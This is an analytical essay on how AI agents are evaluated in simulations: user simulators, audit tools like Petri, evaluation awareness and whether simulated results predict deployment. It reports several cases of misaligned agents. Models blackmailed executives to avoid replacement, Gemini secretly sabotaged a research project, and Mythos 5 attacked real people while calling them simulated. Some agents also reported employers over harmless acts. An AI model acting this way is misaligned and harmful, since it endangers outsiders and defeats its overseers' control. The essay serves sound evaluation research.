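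They also measured how much the choice of simulator, the model that plays the customer, affects the score. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent got these results:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The smaller differences may be due to chance, but the gap of nearly nine points between the two Claude models is hard to attribute to chance. A developer who changed simulators between tests of two versions of an agent could easily mistake such a gap for an improvement in the agent.

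The agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time with American participants and 50 percent of the time with simulated customers on the same 18 tasks. The averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated customers and 39.0 percent with people.

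Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a measure in which such errors can't cancel out:

calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* × |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the agent's success rates with humans and with simulated customers at difficulty level *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. For the two levels just described, the gaps are 30.8 and 21.0 points. With equal weights, the calibration error is 25.9 points, although the average success rates differ by only 4.9 points. Over all six levels, the error for American participants was 15.1 points.

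Part of this pattern would probably appear even if simulated customers behaved exactly like people. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, then used the same runs to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent that succeeds at a task a quarter of the time will fail five times in a row about one time in four. So on tasks chosen because it failed all five runs, the agent will tend to do better on the next attempt, whether a person or a model plays the customer. Each level also had only three tasks, and 11 of the 18 tasks changed levels when the researchers asked the simulated customer to be less polite. The evidence that simulations underestimate agents on hard tasks is therefore weaker than the evidence that the choice of simulator matters.

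This problem doesn't explain the differences between groups of people, who all drew from the same tasks. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

| Participants | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

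Simulated customers were the worst match for speakers of African American English and Indian participants. Among Americans over 55, the agent succeeded on 52.1 percent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4 percent for speakers of African American English, although the second group had only 22 people. The effects of dialect and race can't be separated, because all the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American English speakers were Black. Still, a developer who tested only with simulated customers would not have seen this gap.

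Simple corrections to the prompt made the simulation more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. Asking for less politeness improved the match for African American English speakers, Indians and Kenyans but worsened it for Standard American speakers and Nigerians. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya.

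The causes of failure differed as well. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was responsible for 49 percent of the failures with simulated customers and 24 percent of those with people. With people, the customer was usually at fault, for example through a misunderstanding. This suggests that agents need to be better at handling confused customers than simulations imply. But the participants were playing a role, which may have caused some of these failures. For example, a participant may misread the color of a suitcase in the instructions, while a real shopper who wants a red one is unlikely to forget the color.

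### Too forthcoming and too forgiving

In a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks, which make up the whole benchmark. GPT-5.2 was the agent.

The simulators disclosed more than real people did, and more readily. In one task, a person playing a customer who wanted to return an air purifier sent only a name and postal code, then a username, and later said they were unsure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences and confirmed the item, order number and refund method in a single message. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Overall, 29 percent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. An agent that is bad at asking for missing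 details will do better with a customer who volunteers them.

Simulators also rarely pushed back. When the agent opened the wrong airline reservation, a person bluntly refused to confirm the change and twice wrote that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o apologized and told the agent to add three bags to a reservation the agent had just said was for a different trip. GPT-4o switched to an alternative request in 19.1 percent of its messages, compared with 8.4 percent for people. These percentages come from word lists applied to every message, including those that didn't follow a mistake, so they only roughly measure how customers react to errors.

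The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. Most general-purpose simulators gave it a higher rate, up to 77.8 percent.

After each conversation, the customer filled in a survey. GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three steps. Its answers also indicated much greater willingness to use the agent again, but it rated the agent slightly lower than people did on whether it had completed the task.

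The benchmark's scoring also often differed from people's judgments. In 70.6 percent of the conversations that the scoring program marked as failures, the human customer thought the agent had succeeded. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rightly conclude that a check of the database misses much of what users care about. But customers can't see the database and have little reason to care about the company's policy, so a test of whether an agent follows the rules shouldn't rely on the satisfaction of a customer who asks it to break them. The kitchen firm's sales manager, for example, would be delighted with an agent that paid 480 dollars against a card slip.

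Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined behavior, success rates and ratings into an index from 0 to 100 of how closely simulated users match real ones. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. The team also used its findings to prompt GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human 11 percent on those tasks, but other features became less humanlike and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

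Training a model specifically to act as a user might work better. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Tarek Naous and colleagues in which assistants did substantially worse with simulators trained on real conversations. But a simulator that lowers an agent's performance is not necessarily more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four specialized models, and the agent succeeded less often with each of them than with people. This was apparently because the models had trouble playing a complicated role; one sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

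In this study, GPT-5 also graded each human conversation for effort and good role-playing, and the researchers kept only those that passed. In a sample of 51, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject people who didn't behave as a model would predict, the real gap between people and simulators is larger than reported.

Studies outside τ-bench found some of the same differences. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. The tasks were planning trips, planning meals, choosing gifts and learning a skill. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users tended to ask for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts.

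The most favorable evidence comes from a study of shopping. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and then had a model repeat the tasks while imitating each person. The simulated shoppers took about as many turns as the people did, and their decisions about whether to buy matched people's well (an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1). That score may overstate the similarity, because if most people bought something, a simulated shopper that always bought would also score well. Only about 2 percent of the simulated shoppers chose the same product as the person they were imitating. Such shoppers might help a company find out whether customers can complete a purchase, but not which products its assistant leads them to.

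### Breaking simulators on purpose

Most researchers who use a simulator don't have the resources to repeat the test with hundreds of people, so they check the simulator in simpler ways. In *VISTA* (2026), for instance, two annotators rated simulated users on how human they sounded, how well their messages followed from the conversation, and whether they stuck to their goal. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, warns that even perfect agreement among raters doesn't make a simulation valid, because the conversations they rated may themselves be distorted.

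Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the checks themselves, in a study published in November. They started from real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like apps, games and logos. A model wrote a profile of each user, and another model then played that user with a new agent. The researchers ran each session again with one deliberate fault in the simulated user, keeping the opening request, the files and the agent the same. A good check should give the faulty version a lower score. They tried ten faults:

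| What the fault threatens | Fault | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|---|
| Fair comparison of agents | Favoritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises its work |
| | Grudge | Stays dissatisfied even with good work, because the real user was annoyed with an earlier agent |
| Likeness to users in general | Approving broken work | Accepts whatever the agent delivers |
| | Stopping early | Leaves after about half as many messages as the real user |
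| | Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages |
| Likeness to one particular user | Changed goal | Wants a similar but different product |
| | Forgotten requirements | May stop enforcing the real user's conditions |
| | Changed style | Writes formally instead of casually, for example |
| | Debugging | Diagnoses the agent's mistakes and suggests fixes |
| | Changed language | Switches language after the opening request |

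The researchers adapted three existing sets of checks, from the projects VISTA, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together. A set caught a fault if at least one of its measures reliably fell. The VISTA set caught five faults, and the other two caught six each.

Each set of measures missed faults it wasn't designed to detect. SimulatorArena's measures, which include ratings of how natural the writing and interaction seem, missed changed goals and forgotten requirements. None of VISTA's measures fell when simulated users approved broken work, and even the best one nearly always scored a group of these users above a group of normal simulated users. This is probably because a simulated user that accepts everything stays polite and on topic and never contradicts its profile.

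None of the three sets detected favoritism. The researchers had told the biased simulated user to keep the original goal, requirements and style, and some real customers are generous, so each conversation looks fine by itself. The bias shows only when someone compares how simulated users treat different agents.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues therefore added a check of this kind to their own set. A model labels each user's reactions to the agent's work, and the agent's satisfaction score is

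satisfaction = (acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) ÷ all labeled reactions

The check ranks the agents by this score and compares that ranking with one based on real users' reactions. Favoritism lowered the agreement between the two rankings by 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. With SimulatorArena's ratings, the drop was 0.03, but the uncertainty interval included zero, so this didn't count as catching the favoritism. The difference between catching favoritism and missing it was small by this measure. The new check's advantage was much clearer when every conversation with the favored agent was biased. It then distinguished biased groups from sound ones almost perfectly (0.99, where 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.64 for the best existing measure. When only a tenth of those conversations were biased, the new check did little better than chance.

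The researchers' full set of checks caught all ten faults. It also compares simulated users as a group with real ones, for example in how often they report bugs, and checks whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, requirements and manner. But the same team chose the faults and designed the checks, so the perfect score is less impressive than it would be if someone else had chosen the faults. The checks only just caught the fault of stopping early, because the undamaged simulator wrote more messages than real users do and cutting its conversations short made them look more human.

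Simulators also had some of these faults without any sabotage. In one session, the user had asked for a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the logo and banner as image files, while another gave only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then scored six simulators on 351 real sessions. The three that use the team's own profiles differ only in the model that plays the user:

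| Simulator | Ranking agents | Likeness to users in general | Likeness to one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | **87** | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | **57** | 79 | 74 |
| Profile with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | **84** |
| Profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator led on all three levels, and the one that ranked agents best wasn't the one that behaved most like people.

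### Do agent rankings survive?

Despite their findings, Zhou, Sun and colleagues accept the obvious defense of simulators, which is that they are fast and repeatable, and that a developer choosing between agents may need only the agents' order, not their exact success rates. If simulated customers are equally easy on every agent, the best agent still ranks first.

Simulated users may be easier on some agents than on others. An agent that is good at drawing out missing details gains little from that skill when simulated customers volunteer everything. Neither human study on τ-bench can show whether this happens, because each had people talk to only one agent.

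The six-simulator comparison tested this more directly, by measuring how closely each simulator's ranking of nine agents matched the real users' ranking. It used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of agents in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by all pairs. SimulatorArena's correlation was 0.67, which means that about 30 of the 36 pairs were in the right order and 6 were reversed. The profile-based simulator with Claude Sonnet 5 had the best overall score, but its correlation was 0.44, or about 26 pairs right and 10 reversed. A developer who used it to compare two of these agents, picked at random, would choose the one real users ranked lower more than a quarter of the time. These figures are rough because there were only nine agents, and the same model labeled the reactions of both real and simulated users.

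Simulated users are least reliable at ranking agents of similar quality, which is where developers most need rankings. *AutoSim* (2026) used simulated users to rank systems that answer questions by searching documents, and compared the results with official rankings by NIST, the American standards agency. The rankings agreed fairly well overall, but one system that NIST ranked third came tenth of 14 in AutoSim's ranking. Among the six systems closest in quality, the correlation was 0.87 in the 2024 data but 0.33 in the 2023 data, which means that about 10 of 15 pairs were in the same order as in NIST's ranking.

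AutoSim also ranked systems about as accurately when the model only judged whether the retrieved passages were relevant, without playing a particular user. Ranking systems well is therefore not evidence that a simulator's users are realistic.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise in which developers use simulators to compare many agents, then have people take the simulators' place on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the agents rank in the same order. Choosing between two agents with similar results would require a fairly large set of human tests.

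### What about colleagues?

All of this evidence is about users who talk to an agent one at a time. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) notes that most work on validating simulated users covers one user and one assistant, not groups. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which simulates teams of people and agents, says that researchers still need records of real teams to validate its simulated team members.

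Colleagues who only pass on information are probably the easiest to simulate. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) presents PeopleJoin, a benchmark set in invented organizations of 2 to 20 people. One employee asks the agent a question, and the agent has to find out which colleagues hold the documents that answer it. GPT-4 Turbo plays each colleague from a description and a set of documents. Some colleagues don't have the information but know who does, and the descriptions of who knows what can be vague or wrong. Because the builders know which documents answer each question, they can check both whether the agent contacted the right people and whether its answer was right.

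For that purpose, the simulated colleagues mostly need to report accurately what their documents say. But the kitchen firm's sales manager wants to be reimbursed 480 dollars before the month closes. No study appears to have compared how simulated and real managers respond when an agent refuses them. A researcher could start by showing the same refusal to a few dozen people who file expense claims at work and counting how many find the receipt, argue, or appeal to the bookkeeper's boss.

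## Does the agent notice that the world is invented?

An agent may refuse the sales manager's 480-dollar claim because the receipt is missing, or because it has worked out that the manager is fictional and that someone will read what it does. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. A refusal that depends on this recognition is no evidence of how the agent would behave in a real office. Language models often recognize well-known psychology experiments, and they can also recognize an invented firm from details such as a manager who explains too neatly why the rule shouldn't apply.

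### How a Petri audit works

Much of the evidence on evaluation awareness comes from Petri, the tool with which a model improvises nearly everything around the tested agent. Petri has been part of Anthropic's assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a joint project with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and includes more than 170 ready-made scenarios. An audit set in the kitchen firm would run like this:

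1. The researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test, such as whether the agent pays a claim without a receipt when a manager presses for it.
2. A model called the auditor invents the firm, writes the agent's instructions, defines its tools and sends the first message.
3. When the agent uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result. If the agent opens the ledger, the auditor writes a ledger.
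4. The auditor adapts to what the agent does, and can usually go back and try another approach.
5. A judge model scores the transcript for deception and other misconduct.

The auditor is therefore both the generator and the entire staff, and it knows the purpose of the test. This makes Petri fast, and Anthropic says a researcher can try out an idea about a model's behavior with minutes of work. But the auditor has to make up every file and error message during the conversation, and a ledger that contradicts an earlier one can reveal that the world is invented.

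Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates clues in the environment from clues in the task. Builders can try to remove clues in the environment, such as contradictory ledgers and odd user behavior. Clues in the task, such as unusual authority or conflicting goals, are often the point of the test. For example, removing a manager's pressure from a simulated office would make the office more ordinary, but the simulation would no longer test whether the agent resists pressure.

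Petri 2.0 added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting, and its builders also revised the seed instructions. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47 percent. But the temptations in the revised scenarios were harder to notice, and some agents missed them, which means an agent can get a good score without having resisted anything.

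### Stated suspicion and the ability to tell

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model writes, in its reasoning or its messages, that it may be in a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which some models did so in 17 to 21 percent of audits. This is a lower bound on awareness, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Developers also sometimes release only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, which can hide such statements.

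A second measure tests whether the model can pick out the audit when asked. Researchers show it two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The score is

realism win rate = pairs in which the model picks the audit as more realistic ÷ all pairs

If a researcher has a model compare one audit with each of 20 real conversations, and the model picks the audit as the more realistic twice, the audit's realism win rate is 10 percent. A model that couldn't tell them apart would produce a rate of about 50 percent, and one that always spotted the audit would produce a rate of zero.

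Ahlqvist and colleagues consider the ability to tell which of two transcripts is a test closer to an upper bound on awareness. The model learns from the question that one of the transcripts is a test, and it can read both in full before answering. An agent partway through an expense claim has no such hint.

The two measures can disagree. Of three Claude models in one experiment, Haiku 4.5 had the highest score for stated awareness, but it picked the audit as the more realistic transcript in 66 percent of pairs. The more capable Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in 12 and 3 percent of pairs. A model may therefore voice suspicion often without being good at telling tests from real use, so counting suspicious remarks doesn't always measure correct recognition.

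The result also depends on which real conversations researchers use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) compared real conversations with each other and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to judge the ones containing harmful requests to be tests. A low win rate may therefore result from a dramatic scenario rather than from the auditor's poor imitation of the office.

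### The company that wanted to replace its agent

The best-known invented company in this field is Summit Bridge, from Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that an agent takes on its own initiative. The tested model plays Alex, an agent that oversees the company's email. The emails show that the company is about to replace Alex and that one of its executives is having an affair. In many runs, models from several developers threatened to expose the affair unless the company kept them running.

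In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes Aengus Lynch, who led the study, as saying that the researchers went through hundreds of prompts. They made the chief executive unreachable, had other employees try and fail to change the decision, and set a deadline, so that harmful action looked like the only option left.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 whether it thought the scenario was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded that it was a test. But because the model itself decided which runs were real, whatever led it to call a run real may also have led it to blackmail in that run. Being asked may also have changed its behavior. A cleaner experiment would vary the evidence that the company is real and keep everything else the same.

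Critics said the company was too contrived to show much. Anthropic's researchers partly agreed. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), they wrote that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real settings usually offer other ways out. The blogger nostalgebraist called the research "deeply, offensively unserious" and said it didn't make clear what real danger the scenario represented. Another critic attributed the agent's self-preservation to one line in its instructions about its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Lynch replied that the behavior persisted without that line.

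Nostalgebraist then rewrote the scenario to resemble an ordinary decision to switch to another company's model. Blackmail became rare, but Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to prevent its replacement, which nostalgebraist found more alarming than the original result. Testing a more ordinary version of a scenario is a good way to answer a complaint about realism. Here, the contrived details seem to have influenced which harmful act the agent chose more than whether it resisted replacement.

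In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism of research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They compare this research to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a strong theory. The blackmail scenario is open to the same criticism, since a striking transcript doesn't show why the agent acted as it did.

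Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the scenario as an existence proof. Developers had trained the model not to do such things, even in strange situations, and it did them anyway. The result supports the claim that the training failed somewhere, but not any estimate of how often agents would blackmail real employers. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, in a remark reproduced by Willison (2026), said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. Because the demonstration was chosen for that effect, it is a poor sample of what happens in ordinary offices.

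An agent may also follow a familiar plot without concluding that it is in a test. In Petri's first trials, agents sometimes tried to report an employer for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that narrative patterns may have influenced the agents.

### What happened to the blackmail test

The blackmail test soon became much less useful for Anthropic's own models. According to the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report for that model, Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly in the blackmail scenario and two similar ones. But the model often said it might be in a test, so Anthropic didn't trust the good results and chose not to report them in full. Anthropic added that bad results would still have been concerning.

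Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* later reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had avoided blackmail completely in this evaluation, compared with a rate of up to 96 percent for Opus 4. Haiku 4.5 was the first of these models, and Anthropic had declined to rely on its good results. Better training, recognition of the test or both could explain the improvement.

Some of Anthropic's training experiments help to separate these explanations. Training a model on situations very like the test could greatly reduce blackmail without improving its behavior in a broader set of audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. Training on a small set of examples in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma reduced misconduct in the test as much as training on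 near-copies of the test did, and it also improved behavior in the broader audits. That is evidence of real improvement, although those audits are simulations too.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to find new failures in simulated workplaces. They chose their main examples from runs in which the model didn't state that it was in a test. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined a research project it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it raised the possibility of a test and in 4 of the other 8. The numbers are too small to establish much, but suspicion clearly doesn't always make an agent behave better. The rates don't predict real conduct, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models.

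### Making an audit harder to recognize

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor instructions, tool definitions and program code from actual use. In five scenarios that tempt an agent to cheat on a programming task, these materials raised the realism win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as before. In a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown, the plot made the test recognizable. The same materials left the win rate near zero, whereas rewriting the plot raised it to 15.0 percent, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3 percent.

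Ahlqvist and colleagues used the tested model to improve the audit. Each time the auditor drafts a message or a tool result, a copy of the tested model criticizes the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises it, and another copy of the tested model picks the more realistic version. In the full procedure, four drafts each go through two rounds of revision, and the auditor's next move is then chosen from the winners.

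They also tried a real coding harness, the program that gives a model its standing instructions and tools when it works as a programmer. Petri's auditor normally imitates such a program. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the tested model inside a real one, such as Claude Code, while the auditor still controlled what the model saw. These are the realism win rates:

| Tested model | All scenarios, ordinary audit | All scenarios, with revision | Coding scenarios, ordinary audit | Coding scenarios, real harness |
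|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Revision more than doubled the rate for three of the four models, but Opus 4.8 still picked out the audit in 93 percent of pairs. The harness made a statistically significant difference only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and it didn't reduce stated awareness. Combining the harness with a simpler form of revision worked best for every model in the coding scenarios.

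Clues other than temptation can also reveal a simulation. Ahlqvist and colleagues started some audits with the first message of a real, ordinary coding session and compared the result with the rest of that session. Neither method on its own raised the win rate to 20 percent for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The task was genuine, so something in the simulated surroundings must have revealed that these audits were simulated.

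### Realistic, but no longer the same test

Revision also made audits drift away from what the researcher wanted to test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' score for keeping to the seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 when GPT-5.5 was the tested model, and by less for the other three. The cause was GPT-5.5's criticism, since about 9 percent of its comments took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49 percent of Opus 4.8's.

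In the kitchen firm, for example, a critic might reasonably point out that a real sales manager would look for the receipt before arguing about it. If the auditor then has the manager find it, the office becomes more believable, but the agent has nothing to resist. However, the win rate also rose in audits that stayed close to their instructions, so drift doesn't account for the whole gain.

The revised audits produced different misconduct. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blunt requests for harm, but it more often went along when a plausible colleague made the harm part of routine work. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps, such as writing to a regulator, apparently because the revised scenarios usually included a person it could turn to. The revisions also changed the requests and the available choices, so the change in behavior can't be attributed to lower awareness alone.

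The tested model criticizes the drafts and chooses between them, and another copy of it then decides whether the finished audit looks real. Giving the model this much influence makes sense if the worry is that a particular agent will spot the test, because that agent's judgment then matters most. The final comparison also uses real conversations that the model didn't see while choosing between drafts.

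Still, a higher win rate doesn't prove that the audit resembles real office life, because the auditor may only have removed the clues this model uses. A model can also misjudge real use, as Sonnet 4.5 did when it mistook real harmful conversations for tests. A critic with that bias might remove the harmful incidents that the test needs. A model could even steer the audit away from its own weaknesses to avoid detection. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they didn't investigate it. Having people or an unrelated model make the final comparison would show whether the gain extends beyond this model's judgments, but not whether the agent acts as it would in a real job.

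### How realistic people find the scenarios

Human raters can find test scenarios quite realistic. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, some of which they developed with Petri. One hundred people with experience of AI rated a sample of 100 scenarios, five people to each, and the average realism score was 4.10 out of 5.

That figure averages five ratings, including how clear the user's intention was and whether the scenario tested the right behavior. The two ratings most directly about realism were lower but still good, at 3.91 for how natural the exchange felt and 3.86 for how likely it was in real use. But the raters judged each scenario by itself, while the models in the audit studies compared an audit with a real conversation. This difference may matter a good deal. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, people were better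 than the best model at telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. High ratings therefore don't show that people are easier to fool, and a builder can't use approval by human readers (face validity) as evidence that an agent won't notice the test.

### Mistaking real people for simulated ones

Mistaking real people for simulated ones is more dangerous than the reverse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorized action intended to compromise real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. The model stated that these people were simulated.

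Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in a simulator without internet access. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The investigators edited this summary, inserting up to 16 clarifications indicating that the person was real and unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the person.

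When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued in every run the investigators observed, even with all 16 clarifications. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Several other models also frequently continued in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm someone. An agent's answers about its situation are therefore a poor guide to how it will act.

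The model's reasons for calling the person simulated were often bad. It argued that the person must be an AI agent because their project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the exercise had to have a solution, so this person must be part of it. Sometimes it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake. Every clearly invalid argument the investigators found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They say this is probably motivated reasoning, in which the goal of completing a task influences what the model accepts as true, but they acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

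Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 new simulated exercises. Mythos 5 attempted to harm an outside party in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the other six in 8 percent or fewer. Newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also recognized much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. The researchers say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

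### Does misbehavior in a recognized simulation count?

A model may say that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that anyone is testing its conduct. These two beliefs can bias a result in opposite directions. An agent that thinks the sales manager is fictional may pay the claim because no real money is at stake, which makes it look worse than it would be in a real firm. If it suspects a test of honesty, it may refuse and look better than it would be. Anthropic's rule for Haiku 4.5 is that good results mean little but bad ones remain worrying. This rule addresses the suspicion of a test but not the belief that nothing is real.

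Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. Their main reason is the July incident, in which the model said this and was wrong. OpenAI has also reported such statements in 0.76 percent of its internal agent use, where the work was real. An agent that behaves well only when it believes people are real is unsafe if it often mistakes real people for simulated ones, and more so if it tends to do this when the mistake is convenient. The actions in the new exercises also went beyond what the instructions allowed, whether or not anyone could be hurt.

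Cybersecurity exercises often do contain simulated targets, and attacking them is the agent's job, so a model that correctly identifies a target as fictional and attacks it hasn't shown that it would harm a person. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were made up, and it was right, so its 32 percent may greatly overstate what it would do on the real internet. The July incident also happened during an exercise, where it is easier to mistake a real person for part of the test than it would be in an accounts department. The investigation used a simulator to study the false belief that people were simulated, but inside the simulator that belief was true. The main analysis of the incident excludes GPT-6 Astra for this reason.

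These objections count mainly against using the rates as forecasts. They are weaker against the mismatch between what Mythos 5 did and what it said. Given the same edited summaries, it carried on when it resumed the task, but when investigators questioned it instead, it usually said that carrying on would harm a real person. If it had guessed that the world was fake, it would probably have answered differently. For the kitchen firm, a developer could run the same claim with increasingly strong evidence that the manager is real, such as payroll records and a working telephone number, and record what the agent says about the manager and whether it pays. If the agent keeps paying however strong the evidence, its remark that the manager is fictional does little to excuse the payments.

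## Do results from simulation predict behavior in deployment?

Suppose an agent in the invented kitchen firm pays 12 of every 100 claims that lack a receipt. The most direct way to test whether that figure predicts behavior in deployment is to record it as a forecast, deploy the same agent in a real firm, and count how many such claims it pays. If it pays about 12 percent there too, the simulation has some predictive validity, even if its sales manager sounds stilted. Comparing simulated customers with people, or checking whether an agent can spot an audit, gives only indirect evidence of predictive validity.

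Researchers rarely test directly whether a simulation predicts behavior in deployment. They have to record the forecast before seeing the outcome, then measure the same behavior in the same way afterwards, usually in records that a company keeps private. The developer also has to release the same agent that was in the simulation. If the forecast is alarming, a responsible developer will change the agent before release, so the worst forecasts never get checked. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) points out that robotics researchers have studied the gap between simulator and reality extensively, and criticizes researchers on AI agents for treating it as a new problem.

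### Replaying real conversations

The largest test of this kind appears to be OpenAI's. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off just after a message from the user.
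2. The new, unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model counts how often each known kind of misbehavior occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader counts the same things in the new model's real conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing sexual content or lying about using tools. The researchers committed to their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, and reconstructed forecasts for earlier models afterwards.

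The first comparison was between the simulation and OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases that both methods covered, the real rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92 percent), and the usual tests did so in 7 (54 percent). In three of their six misses, the usual tests showed no difference between the models, because the prompts about extremism had produced no failures from either one. The gap is narrower when smaller changes are included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

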